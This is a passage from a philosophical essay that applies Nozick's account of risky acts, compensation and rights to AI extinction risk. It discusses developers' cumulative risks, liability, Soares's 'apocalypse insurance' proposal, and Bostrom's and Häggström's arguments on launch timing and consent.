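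Still, 0.1%, 1% and 10% cover most of the range. The table assumes that one project carries the whole risk of killing all eight billion people, that the developer intends no harm, that people would accept payment for a risk of death at a rate of $1 million per life, and that Sobel's ratio is 20 to 1.

| Answer | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every risk violates rights | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
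| No risk does until it causes harm | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Overt act needed | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Fixed limit of 0.5% | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Pay everyone at risk | $8 trillion | $80 trillion | $800 trillion |
| Sobel's scale | Must save 160 million lives | Must save 1.6 billion lives | Must save 16 billion lives |
| Nozick's knowledge principle | Perhaps permitted, after the best feasible checks | Probably forbidden | Forbidden |

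The first three answers are the same in every column. This is a good reason to reject them, because a theory of risk should distinguish a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone from a one-in-ten chance.

Paying everyone $1,000 for a 0.1% risk would cost $8 trillion, which no company has, though many people might accept the offer. Compensating everyone for a 10% risk would cost several times what the world produces in a year, and hardly anyone would accept the offer anyway. On Sobel's scale, with a ratio of 20, a project with a 0.1% risk must be expected to save about as many people as die worldwide in two or three years, which is conceivable for a technology that cured the most common diseases. A project with a 10% risk would have to save twice as many people as are now alive. At that ratio, no project with a risk above 5% could qualify by saving people now living, although a developer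 could add other benefits or count future generations. Sobel offers 20 only as an example, and a ratio of 5 would raise the limit to 20%.

The entries for the knowledge principle are the least certain, because Nozick does not say how much doubt may remain after a person has checked. But someone who still thinks her system has a 10% chance of killing everybody has not ascertained that it is safe.

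### Accepting cars and refusing AI

Some people think it is inconsistent to object to a small chance of an AI disaster while still driving, flying and buying goods from factories that pollute. Each of these activities kills strangers who never agreed to the risk. Nozick's railway example makes the argument harder to dismiss, since people accept a risk from trains that they would refuse from a gun.

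The comparison with driving supports the argument when the estimated risk of extinction is low. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, or roughly one in 8,500. A 0.1% chance of extinction spread over ten years gives each person about a one-in-10,000 chance of dying each year, which is slightly less. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.4% by 2100 implies an even smaller annual risk. Someone who drives to work but would forbid AI at any probability of extinction above zero therefore needs to explain why they treat the two risks differently.

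A 1% risk over ten years works out to about eight times the annual risk of American traffic, and a 10% risk to nearly ninety times. A person can consistently accept one danger and refuse another ninety times as great. She may also say that she accepted driving only under certain conditions. Drivers need licences, cars need brakes, and the police arrest drunk drivers before they hit anyone. To be consistent, she would accept AI under rules at least as strict for the same level of danger.

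She might add that nearly everyone gets something back from the risks of traffic, as Fried's pool requires, and that road deaths happen one at a time, so if a car kills her, her children survive her. Sobel's objection about numbers applies because a risk that is tolerable for each person separately may be intolerable when it falls on everyone at once. The developer can reply that AI might also save her children. That may be true, but it is an argument about the size of the benefits, which her willingness to drive does not settle.

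## Small risks from many developers

When many people each stay below a limit on the danger one person may impose, the total danger may still be too great. Nozick raises this problem about risky acts in general and again about independents who punish people by unreliable methods (pp. 73–74, 88–90). A village might tolerate one man who is a little careless in deciding who is guilty. If hundreds of people did the same, the small chances of punishing someone wrongly would add up to a serious danger for everybody. Nozick thinks the villagers could then band together and "prohibit the totality", but he cannot say which of the careless people they may stop.

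### Fifty developers

Suppose people may forbid anyone to give them more than a one-in-10,000 chance of dying each year, which is slightly less than the risk from American traffic. Fifty AI developers each have a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a disaster that kills 80 million people, or one person in a hundred. Each developer therefore gives each person a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, a tenth of the limit. (If the disaster would kill everyone, a single developer would exceed the limit ten times over, and the problem would not arise.)

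This calculation assumes that the risks are independent, meaning that a disaster at one developer doesn't change the chance of a disaster at another. The chance that all fifty get through a year safely is 0.999^50, or about 95.1%, which leaves a 4.9% chance of at least one disaster. Over ten years, that chance rises to 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. Each person's yearly risk of death is about one in 2,000, which is five times the limit, so at most ten developers could work at once without exceeding it.

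The risks are probably not independent, because developers copy one another's methods and hire one another's staff. If all fifty relied on the same safety technique, and it failed either for all of them or for none, the chance of a disaster would be only 0.1% a year and 1% over ten years. But fifty failures at once might kill far more people than one. If each failure killed a different 80 million people, four billion would die, and each person's annual risk of death would still be one in 2,000.

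Developers may also share a risk because nobody knows how dangerous the technology is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is harmless and a 50% chance that each developer has a 0.2% risk of causing a disaster each year. The average yearly risk per developer is still 0.1%, but the chance of a disaster within ten years falls from 39% to about 32%. Ten years without a disaster would then raise the probability that AI is harmless from 50% to about 73%.

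### Nobody to choose the ten

Someone has to decide which ten of the fifty developers continue. A protective agency may not make this choice, since on Nozick's view it has only the rights its clients transfer to it. People can sometimes combine their rights to do what none could do alone. For example, two neighbours who each own half of a driveway can together let a lorry use all of it, but only because each has the right to admit it to his own half. No individual has the right to choose which developers continue, so even a million individuals have no such right to combine.

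Keeping the ten most useful developers would require someone entitled to rank them, and nobody in a state of nature is. The oldest developers could not claim priority under Nozick's rule favouring whoever first claims unowned land, because a share of the danger to other people is not unowned land. In *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, an MIT doctoral thesis, Rabinowitz (1978) considers a factory that was running before its neighbours moved in. He argues that only the good effects of rewarding early arrival could justify giving the factory priority, and that Nozick's method excludes such a reason.

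### Why voluntary limits unravel

Nozick suggests that the independents might settle the matter themselves by drawing lots for a limited number of rights to continue, and perhaps selling those rights to one another (p. 89). But he expects each of them to prefer staying out of such an agreement, because the others would probably stop short of the danger line and leave room for an outsider to carry on. Even if they went right up to the line, nobody could explain why the outsider's activities should be forbidden rather than theirs.

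Suppose the fifty developers plan a lottery for ten places, each worth $1 billion a year. A developer who joins has a one-in-five chance of a place, worth $200 million a year on average, while one who stays out keeps the full $1 billion. If five stay out, only five places remain for the other 45, and joining is worth about $111 million. If ten stay out, no places remain, and the other forty would get nothing for agreeing to stop.

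Competition makes this worse. An outsider in Nozick's example gains only the freedom to go on as before, whereas an AI developer who refuses to pause can also take customers and staff from those who pause. She may expect her rivals to work more dangerously than she would. Racing may also make every developer less careful. If this doubled each developer's risk to 0.2%, the chance of a disaster within ten years would rise from 39% to 63%.

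Nozick claims that an agreement that needs nearly everyone will serve its purpose whether or not any one person joins (p. 90). That is plausible for hundreds of independents, but much less so for three leading AI developers. Each could promise to stop on the condition that the other two also stop. Breaking the agreement would then restart the race, so a developer who preferred a pause to a race would have a reason to keep her word. The agreement would still work only if the three could check on one another and nobody else caught up.

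### Whether one developer makes a difference

A developer who stays out of a joint effort to limit risk can tell herself that the total risk will be too high whatever she does. Kagan (2011) examines this excuse in *Do I Make a Difference?* He imagines thousands of factories whose poisons scatter so widely that nobody breathes more than one molecule from any one of them. The combined pollution makes many people ill, but each owner can say that one molecule fewer would have helped nobody.

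Kagan replies that many such cases contain a hidden threshold. A butcher might order a new crate of 25 chickens after every 25 sales. Most customers have no effect on the number of chickens raised, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more. A customer who doesn't know whether her purchase will trigger an order can expect, on average, to cause one more chicken to be raised. In general, if n acts together do harm B and good g, the expected net effect of each act is (g − B)/n, which is negative whenever the harm exceeds the good.

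Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, rejects this answer. A shopper may know enough about the slack in the supply chain to be confident that she is nowhere near a threshold, so the average misleads her. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that some acts have no chance of making a difference, and others have a chance too small to matter in practice. In one of her examples, from Derek Parfit, ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men. Each pint gives each man one extra drop, which he cannot feel, but all the pints together would end his suffering.

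Nefsky argues in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* that calling a person who keeps her pint unfair to those who give theirs assumes what it needs to prove, because withholding something useless does not seem unfair. According to *What Is the Point of Helping?*, some philosophers accept that conclusion and regard these cases as merely unfortunate, much like failures of coordination. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, instead holds that a pint can make progress towards relieving the men even if it does not by itself change how they feel.

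This dispute mostly does not apply to the fifty developers. If their risks are independent, each could cause a disaster regardless of what the others do. A 0.1% annual chance of killing 80 million people amounts to 80,000 expected deaths a year, so it matters a great deal whether a developer stops. The excuse that her stopping would make little difference is stronger if a rival would do the same work in her place, or if all fifty would fail together for the same reason. It is also stronger for public fear, since, as Nozick notes, one fewer risky act would probably not reduce it.

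But even if one developer's work makes a difference, it may not violate anyone's rights. Budolfson observes that a single act in such cases does not seem to violate rights. A developer may conclude from Kagan's arithmetic that she ought to stop, but Nozick would still ask what entitles anyone to make her stop.

### Shares, taxes and lawsuits

Nozick discusses practical remedies mainly in a note on pollution (pp. 79–81). He thinks a society should allow a polluting activity if its benefits exceed its costs, and that the best test is whether the people who benefit would pay enough to compensate the people who are harmed. For example, passengers who want noisier planes should pay through their fares to soundproof the houses near the airport and to compensate for any remaining loss in the houses' value.

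The note mentions a proposal by the economist J. H. Dales to sell transferable rights to pollute. An authority could similarly auction ten shares of AI risk. It would not have to rank the developers, since those who expected the most profit would bid highest. If the share a developer needed depended on her risk, she could halve her risk and sell half her share. But the authority would have to measure everyone's risk, decide how many shares to sell, and stop anyone without a share. Nozick calls Dales's scheme elegant but regrets that it requires a central decision about the total amount of pollution.

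A tax would let the number of developers vary. If a life is valued at $1 million, each developer that imposed a one-in-100,000 annual risk of death on everyone would owe $10 a year per person, or $80 billion a year. Developers that could not earn that much would stop. But a tax, too, needs a central body to set the rate and collect the money (p. 74).

Group lawsuits need less authority, since they require only courts, which a minimal state already has. Nozick imagines a polluter who costs every American twenty cents. The total today would be about $68 million, yet no one would sue to recover twenty cents. He suggests letting any lawyer sue on behalf of the public, pay a share to each person who claims it, and live on the unclaimed money. An AI developer whose agents used a little of every household's computing power could face such a suit. However, the lawyer must know whom to sue, and a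 lawyer who profits from acting first may settle for too little. These suits also address only damage already done, so they would not keep fifty small risks below a limit before a disaster happened.

Market-share liability deals with victims who cannot tell who harmed them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman blamed her cancer on a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. Many companies had made the drug, and she could not identify which one had made her mother's pills. The Supreme Court of California allowed her to recover damages from companies in proportion to their market shares, unless a company could prove that it had not made the pills.

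A court could divide the damage from an untraceable AI system in the same way, but it would need the power to make a developer pay for harm she may not have caused. That power fits better with a scheme that compensates everyone put at risk than with one that compensates only for actual boundary crossings. The court would also have to choose the right measure of each developer's share, because a careful developer with many customers may have created less risk than a reckless one with few.

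### Rabinowitz's objection

Rabinowitz thinks cumulative risk is fatal to Nozick's method. He calls a problem emergent if a theorist's clear principles settle easier cases but need further principles or arguments to settle it. Nozick's rule against aggression deals clearly with theft and assault, but it was never meant to settle how fifty people, none of whom is attacking anyone, should divide up a tolerable amount of danger.

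Rabinowitz argues that Nozick cannot fill the gap because he accepts two constraints. Nozick allows force only where a person acting alone in a state of nature could rightly use it, and he judges each risky act as if nobody else were acting. Rabinowitz imagines factories on one side of a lake whose smoke blows across to the other. Together the factories frighten the people there, but no single factory is dangerous enough to forbid. The victims' protective agency can make the owners pay for actual damage but can do nothing more without the owners' consent.

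Suppose next that one man owns all the factories. His neighbours may order him to reduce the danger, so he sells each factory to a different buyer. The factories produce the same smoke, but the neighbours can no longer order a reduction. An AI company could likewise split ten risky projects among ten separate companies. Nozick could treat a sham sale as the work of one person, since the new owners would be acting together, but he has no such answer to a genuine sale.

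Nozick could avoid this result without giving groups any new rights. Rabinowitz points out that each person might have a right against total risk above some level, and might be entitled to enforce rules that kept other people's combined activities below it. A single herder could then limit the fifty developers. This principle fits Nozick's view of groups but conflicts with his practice of judging acts one at a time. A practical drawback is that eight billion people could each publish different rules.

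Rabinowitz also argues that Nozick judges acts in combination in his account of property. Nozick follows Locke in holding that a person may not appropriate a resource if this leaves others worse off in certain ways. He concludes that nobody may acquire all the drinkable water in the world, even by a series of purchases that are each innocent. To meet the possible reply that a single buyer planned the purchases, Rabinowitz changes the example so that a man buys ninety percent of the water and a natural catastrophe destroys the rest. The result is just as intolerable, though no single act was wrong. If Nozick would interfere with the man's contracts, it is hard to see why he could not interfere with the factories too.

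Rabinowitz would replace Nozick's approach with public rules. He suggests, for example, rules that keep everyone's risk below a fixed level, compensate people when risky acts cross their boundaries, and compensate people disadvantaged by a prohibition. Among the rules that do all this, people should choose those that produce the most good overall. Democratic procedures would determine who writes and enforces the rules, because people will disagree about them and tend to favour their own interests. This is a better answer to the problem of the fifty developers than anything Nozick offers. But it would require Nozick to accept that people can share a responsibility they never agreed to, which he would regard as giving up the main point of his theory.

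### Enforcing a worldwide limit

Rabinowitz's solution suits a country with elections better than it suits the world, which has no elected body that could make rules for every developer. Governments could agree to divide the ten places among themselves, but they would face the same temptation as the developers, because a country that stayed out could welcome companies the others had turned away. On Nozick's theory, governments that separately have no right to choose the ten would not gain that right by signing a treaty.

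Nozick's remark that people may prohibit the totality suggests another approach, which he does not develop. The people at risk could forbid all fifty developers to continue until they agreed among themselves how to stay below the limit. No government would pick the ten, and no developer would gain by refusing to join, since everyone without an agreement would have to stop. A developer whose own risk is small could fairly complain that she was losing liberty because of what the other 49 were doing. Nozick thinks it "unnecessarily stringent" to ban every act in such a group (p. 74), but a ban that ended with an agreement would be less severe than a permanent one.

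Nozick allows anyone to act in self-defence, so any government could claim to enforce this ban on behalf of its citizens. Kenya would have as good a claim as the United States, but few countries could force a foreign developer to stop, and those that could might not enforce the ban against their own companies. Rabinowitz warns that people left to bargain without shared rules will reach settlements that reflect their relative power, and a worldwide limit set by the strongest countries would be such a settlement. A treaty among most governments would be more impartial. To justify using force against a developer in a country that had refused to sign, its members would still have to claim that she had no right to add even a small risk to a total that was already too high.

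## Death, extinction and other harms that cannot be compensated

A developer who keeps her risk within an agreed limit may still kill someone, and she cannot compensate the dead. Nozick remarks that if a rule permits an injury only when the injurer compensates the victim, and nobody could do so, the rule in effect forbids the injury (p. 66). A killer can pay his victim's widow, but he cannot restore the victim to the position he would otherwise have been in. Some losses short of death are similar. If a removal firm smashes furniture that a family has owned for generations, its insurer may pay almost nothing because the furniture had little market value, while the family might think no sum was enough.

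This remark applies to acts that are certain to kill. It can't apply in the same way to acts that might kill, since banning all of those would ban driving. Nozick sets the problem aside on page 66 and returns to it on page 77.

### Selling the right to be paid for one's own death

Suppose the law makes anyone who causes a death pay the victim's estate. Nozick says that trying to compensate the victim through gifts to relatives or charities, or an elaborate grave, has obvious flaws from the victim's point of view (p. 77). He suggests that people could benefit while alive by selling the right to the payment. A firm would buy this right from many people and collect the payment whenever one of them was killed.

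If a fleet of self-driving taxis gives each of a city's million residents a one-in-100,000 chance of dying each year, and courts award $10 million for a death, the right to collect that award for one year is worth $10 million ÷ 100,000 = $100. Nozick says the price could not exceed this expected value and would fall below it by an amount that depends on interest rates and competition among buyers. If a firm buys every resident's right for $90, it pays $90 million and expects to collect $100 million for ten deaths. Every resident, including those later killed, has $90 to spend while alive.

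Nozick admits that $90 does not fully compensate those ten, and that everyone else profits even though they did not die. But he thinks each person might consider the arrangement reasonably satisfactory beforehand. The sale turns a system that pays only for actual deaths into one that pays everyone at risk, which is another of his three options for risky acts. He also notes that people would have a financial incentive to raise the official value of their own lives. But a resident who thinks $10 million is too little for her life has to accept what the court decides.

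### Why nobody would buy the right

Suppose a developer's system has a 1% chance of killing everyone. A woman offers to sell her right to the $10 million that the developer would owe for her death. The buyer could collect only if he, the developer and some court survived her, but if the system kills her, it kills them too. He therefore offers nothing for the right, although her expected loss is 1% of $10 million, or $100,000.

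Suppose a person can sell her right to be compensated for her death. Let p be the probability that she dies in a disaster that other people survive, q the probability that everyone dies, and V the payment for a death. Her expected loss is (p + q) × V, but no buyer would offer more than p × V, because nobody could collect if everyone died. If p is 0.1%, q is 1% and V is $10 million, her expected loss is $110,000, but she can sell her right for at most $10,000.

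The price would collapse even for disasters far smaller than extinction. The firm in the taxi example can expect about ten deaths a year, because the accidents are largely unconnected. An AI disaster that killed 80 million people would give the firm claims worth $800 trillion against one developer on the same day. A sensible buyer would know that the developer could never pay, and would offer very little for the claims.

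If the law required payment only after a death, extinction would be the cheapest disaster for a developer to risk, because no one would be left to receive the money, including relatives and charities. A developer who might kill half of humanity would at least face claims from the other half. People could be paid for a risk of extinction only beforehand, and the money would have to arrive early enough for them to use it. A payment thirty years before extinction would be worth much more to them than one a month before.

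### Apocalypse insurance

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Nate Soares proposed a payment of this kind, which he called apocalypse insurance. He thinks superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, and he wanted to show that libertarians have reason to object to AI companies' work. His argument begins with ordinary liability insurance, which lets people pool their money so that the unlucky ones can pay for the damage they do. Soares calls it "theft with extra steps" to take large risks with other people's lives without being able to pay for the damage, because the risk-taker keeps the gains if things go well and leaves the losses to others if they don't.

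People told Soares that an insurer would gladly sell a policy against destroying the world for almost nothing, since it would never have to pay a claim. He replied that this insurance must pay out in advance, to each person whose life the developer endangers. He compared this to air travel, where planes occasionally crash into houses. A strict libertarian might charge airlines a tiny sum for flying over her house, which would give them a reason to build safer planes. Likewise, more reckless AI developers would owe more. Soares would have liked people to enforce the scheme without force, by refusing to trade with companies that did not pay.

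One commenter objected that a payment made before the disaster isn't really insurance. It is closer to a price, and Soares describes it as one side of a trade. But people can refuse a trade. If the developer may pay them and go ahead whether or not they agree, she is compensating them without their consent, as in Nozick's option of paying everyone at risk, and someone else has to decide how much they get.

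Another commenter estimated how much compensation the industry would owe. He took the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of the risk and valued the world at twenty years of its economic output. Output in 2023 was about $105 trillion, which makes the total about $2,100 trillion, and 0.38% of that is about $8 trillion. If the industry paid this in 77 equal yearly instalments until 2100, it would owe about $100 billion a year. Each person alive would receive about $13 a year, or $1,000 in all.

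The commenter warned that this was a vast underestimate because it left out the value of human life. His figure works out to about $260,000 per person. At $10 million per person, the bill would be about $3.9 trillion a year. He was also uneasy about how widely the calculation would apply. Even on his low valuation, anyone with more than a one-in-25-million chance of destroying the world would owe $1 million a year. That might bankrupt a biologist who worked with dangerous viruses, though he conceded that this might be fair.

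### Objections to the price

The bill depends on the probability of extinction, which nobody can establish. If that probability is 10% rather than 0.38%, the $100 billion becomes about $2.7 trillion a year. Soares hoped that large prediction markets, in which people bet real money on future events, could supply the figure. But nobody could collect on a winning bet on extinction, just as nobody could collect compensation after it. Traders who expected everyone to die would have no reason to bet on it, so the market would understate the danger as they saw it. Markets in lesser disasters would work better, but it is hard to say how much they would reveal about the chance of extinction.

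Some people might also refuse any price. One commenter said he would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but that if he already had $50 million, no sum would persuade him. Since developers would have to satisfy everyone, he thought a single rich person could make them uninsurable.

Economists can explain why no amount of money would compensate someone for a large risk of death. Extra money is worth less to people the more they have, and there may be a limit to how much it can improve their lives. Suppose a woman values her present life at 100, the richest life imaginable at 125, and death at 0. She should accept a risk x of dying only if (1 − x) × 125 is at least 100, so no payment could compensate her for a risk above 20%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies similar reasoning to a planner who decides for a whole society whether to build transformative AI. In some versions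 of the model, the future without AI has infinite value, so the planner refuses any risk of extinction. That result comes from adding up value over an endless future. Real people are less cautious and accept small risks of death for minor benefits, as even a billionaire does when crossing the road to buy a newspaper.

Nearly everyone would accept some sum of money to bear a small risk. If no sum would compensate someone for a large risk, Nozick's remark on page 66 applies, and the risk is in effect forbidden. A government could set an average price and ignore such people, but it could not then claim to have compensated them.

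Soares would let developers pay partly with a share of what their technology eventually earned. A commenter thought this loophole made the plan almost worthless. OpenAI might promise humanity 90% of the universe if it built superintelligence, then raise its offer to 91% when charged for the risk. One percent of the universe is worth far more than $100 billion, but the company would only have made a larger promise, and the danger would be the same. But if developers had to pay in cash, the cost might stop a project with a 0.38% chance of destroying the world and a 99% chance of making it a paradise.

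A promise of future wealth can be worth something to a person who expects to live to collect it. She would also need a way to enforce it, which might be hard against a company that controlled a superintelligence. Soares objected that developers do not own the stars and so cannot give them away. He also asked how much of the gain developers could claim to have created. If a safer company would have built the same system a few years later, the reckless one has only made the gain arrive a few years sooner.

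A commenter with libertarian sympathies worried that an official who could charge people for harm they had not yet done could use that power against any activity he disliked. Another commenter said that a city might fine gay people for hurricanes it believed God would send to punish them. Others answered that courts can tell real harms like pollution from imaginary ones like God's hurricanes. That is a good answer for hurricanes, but courts would find it much harder to settle a dispute about AI in which the experts disagree.

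Soares agreed that his proposal was underspecified and said he had not meant to recommend a policy. He argued that people who risk what belongs to others without being able to pay for it commit an indirect kind of theft, and that when everyone might die, the payment has to come first. He concluded that even a believer in free markets should think it very wrong to let companies carry on with so little understanding of what they are building. He wants governments to enforce a worldwide shutdown because he doubts that the world could organise anything like his scheme.

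This is a reasonable defence, since a debt can exist even if nobody can collect it. But Soares's description of uncovered risk as theft is too broad for Nozick, who thought that a free society could not forbid every risk people were unable to pay for. Lighting a stove without insurance, for example, is not theft. The charge is plausible against AI developers only if they create a large danger, and Soares still has to persuade people that they do.

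### Longer lives as payment

A developer might say that she will compensate people with cures. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

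In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching it kills everybody at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest worthwhile risk would be 33%.

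Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once, and he does not claim that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models allow for such caution and for progress in safety. In one of them, the decision-maker strongly dislikes risk, the risk starts at 50%, and researchers reduce it by a tenth of its current level each year. The best plan in that model is to wait nine years, when the risk would still be about 19%.

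Even a large expected gain is an odd form of compensation. Suppose a man plays Russian roulette on you after promising you $10 million if you survive. You might be glad of the offer beforehand. But if you die, you get nothing, and if you survive, you are paid for an injury you never suffered. In Nozick's resale scheme, the people who die have at least received their money first. A developer who offers future cures as compensation can compensate only survivors, and extinction leaves none. She will probably also charge for the cures, so patients would be funding their own compensation.

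The benefit depends on what would have happened otherwise. Bostrom's 97% comes from comparing an immediate launch with never building superintelligence. If a safe system would be ready in five years, an immediate launch spares people only a five-year wait. The average person in his model has about a 12% chance of dying in that time, so an immediate launch would lengthen her expected life only if its risk were below about 11%. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to provide, so waiting would not shorten his expected life, though he might accept a small risk to enjoy a better life sooner. A woman with a 10% chance of dying each year could gain from an immediate launch with a risk of up to about 41%.

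Bostrom recognises that people's interests conflict in this way, and says the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch. A planner could weigh the old woman's gain against the young man's loss, but Nozick does not allow this, because her extra years do not compensate him.

People also differ in what they want. Bostrom argues against the view that a life of about seventy years is full and that more years add little. But Nozick's full compensation leaves a person no worse off in her own view, so a woman who wants only seventy years would not count 1,400 years as compensation, even if Bostrom is right that she should. Bostrom also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. He takes this as evidence that old people value staying alive. It also suggests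 that the people with most to gain from an early launch might be reluctant to risk the time they have left.

A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that Bostrom's surgery seemed to go ahead whatever the patient wanted. Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that analysing the trade-offs can help her choose. If so, the comparison with surgery supports Nozick, because a surgeon who believes an operation will prolong a patient's life still needs her permission. But a developer, unlike a surgeon, can't restrict the procedure to people who want it, because superintelligence can't be launched only for them.

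The mathematician Olle Häggström gives a similar example in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). You are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge begins to lift, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would share the benefit, but the decision is still theirs, and Häggström expects any sane person to refuse.

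In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticizes Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. Häggström thinks most people would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000, though he offers no survey. He asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, but not of everyone, since that would amount to a ban. In Nozick's theory, a majority can accept a risk only on its own behalf, but Häggström's condition is still far stricter than any that developers have met.

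### What future people are owed

A critic of Bostrom's simple model imagined that superintelligence was certain to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years. Each person's life expectancy would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, slightly better than the present 40. Hardly anyone would accept this, yet in the model it is equivalent to a 97% chance that everyone dies. The critic thought the chance of extinction was worse, because in the first case the surviving 3% could have descendants. Bostrom replied that killing a random group might differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers were the same, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes.

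Most people care about what outlives them. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) points out that having children can partly make up for one's own risk of death but not for the risk of extinction. This matters for the price of apocalypse insurance. Economists often estimate the value of a life from the extra wages people accept for dangerous jobs, but a miner who takes such a job expects his children to survive him. He might want much more money for an equal chance of dying with them.

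This counts the loss to living people who care about the future. It is harder to say whether a developer would owe anything to the future people themselves. If AI kills everyone next year, a child who would have been born in 2050 never exists, and so is not a victim who could be compensated. On this view, the developer violates the rights of only the eight billion people alive now. Even if she did owe future generations compensation, she could not pay it, because a fund for them could pay out only if the disaster did not happen.

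Many people will think this misses the worst thing about extinction, which is the loss of future generations. Bostrom deliberately leaves them out of his paper, although his earlier work showed that even a very long delay could be worthwhile for their sake. Häggström, who cares about future generations, is furious about this. A commenter on the forum version applied the same reasoning to our ancestors. If they had counted only their own interests, they might have risked everything for a small chance of immortality, and we would probably not be here.

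Another commenter replied that most people care far more about their living relatives than about distant descendants. He pointed to falling birth rates and to a study in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. Even if he is right about how much people care about their descendants, they may care less than they should. Nozick's theory is compatible with this criticism, since a developer could treat future generations very badly without violating anyone's rights.

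### Catastrophic moral horror

If nobody could compensate for extinction, perhaps people may violate rights to prevent it. Nozick hoped largely to avoid the question of whether people may violate rights to avert "catastrophic moral horror" (p. 30), and he left open what his theory would look like with such an exception.

A point Nozick makes on the next page helps explain his reluctance. Suppose someone lends you a tool on condition that you never use it in a certain way unless the gain would exceed some amount. Nozick says that it is still a tool, even though you can't use it entirely as you like. By the same reasoning, if people's rights gave way whenever enough was at stake, people would still be tools to some extent.

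Absolute constraints are also hard to accept. They would forbid a doctor to take a stranger's boat without permission, even to deliver the only vaccine against a plague that would otherwise kill everyone, and hardly anyone would tell her not to take it.

A government could sometimes stop a dangerous developer without relying on an exception for catastrophe. Nozick says that the ban on aggression does not rule out defensive force against an innocent person who is a threat, such as a man someone has thrown down a well on top of you (p. 34). If a system is likely to kill people, stopping it may count as defence. The exception matters when the government uses force against people who threaten nobody, for example by seizing a hospital's computers to keep a runaway system from using them, or by compelling a retired programmer to help shut it down.

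A developer might appeal to the same exception, arguing that 170,000 deaths a day are a moral horror and that she may endanger people without their consent to end it sooner. About 62 million people die each year, while a 1% risk of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Even if her system ended all death on its first day, she would have to bring that day forward by more than fifteen months to prevent more deaths than she would cause in expectation. At a 10% risk, she would have to bring it forward by almost thirteen years.

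But an exception that applied whenever violating a right would lower the expected number of deaths would leave little of side constraints. A narrower exception would let people violate a right only if this was very likely to prevent a catastrophe and did not risk another of the same size. It would cover the doctor who takes the boat and might cover the government that seizes the computers, but it would not cover a developer whose own project might kill everyone.

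Even a narrow exception could be dangerous, because a man who believed that a laboratory was about to destroy the world might feel entitled to burn it down. Nozick's principle about knowledge gives one reason to stop him, since an outsider has almost certainly not checked from the best feasible position that the danger is real. Those who do meet the exception's conditions should still pay for what they take, even in an emergency. The hospital, for example, can be compensated for its computers.

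## Developers who could not pay for the damage: liability, insurance and bonds

Money could make up for most damage short of death, but the developer often would not have enough. Nozick asks whether people may take risks when they could not pay for the damage and have no insurance (pp. 78–79). If the law forbids all such acts, it will punish people who have harmed nobody. Since almost anything a person does carries some risk to others, people without much money could do very little. If the law allows such acts, victims will be left with losses that nobody can make good, and Nozick asks, "Why should some have to bear the costs of others' freedom?"

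Nozick distinguishes a rule that people must pay for any damage they do from a rule that they must be able to pay before they start. Only the second rule could stop a careful person who would never have hurt anyone. His example is a man with epilepsy who might drive all his life without an accident. Nobody can know beforehand that he will drive safely, but Nozick doubts that he should bear the whole burden of other people's ignorance.

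AI makes both sides of the dilemma worse. A student who publishes a small program could not pay for the damage if a hospital came to rely on it and it failed. If developers needed cover for the worst case, only a few very rich companies could work on AI, and if the worst case were bad enough, nobody could. But without such a rule, a company with modest assets can risk the property of millions of strangers.

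### Why limited assets make a company careless

The economist Steven Shavell (1986) shows in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone who is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court could award, treats an enormous liability as if it were equal to his assets, because he can't lose more than he has.

Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the company can pay at most $50 billion, so its expected liability is $0.5 billion. It bears a twentieth of the expected harm, and strangers bear the rest.

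Shavell concludes that a company in this position will take on projects it should avoid and spend too little on safety. This company would release a system that earned it $1 billion, although the expected harm is $10 billion. A safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected harm but cut the company's own expected liability by only $0.25 billion, so the company would not buy it if it cost $0.4 billion.

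That calculation assumes strict liability, under which a company owes compensation however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes the care courts require owes nothing. If courts required the safeguard, buying it would save the company the whole $0.5 billion, so the purchase would make sense. Shavell concludes that the judgment-proof problem is less severe under negligence. But a company that bought the safeguard would owe the victims nothing for the remaining $5 billion of expected harm.

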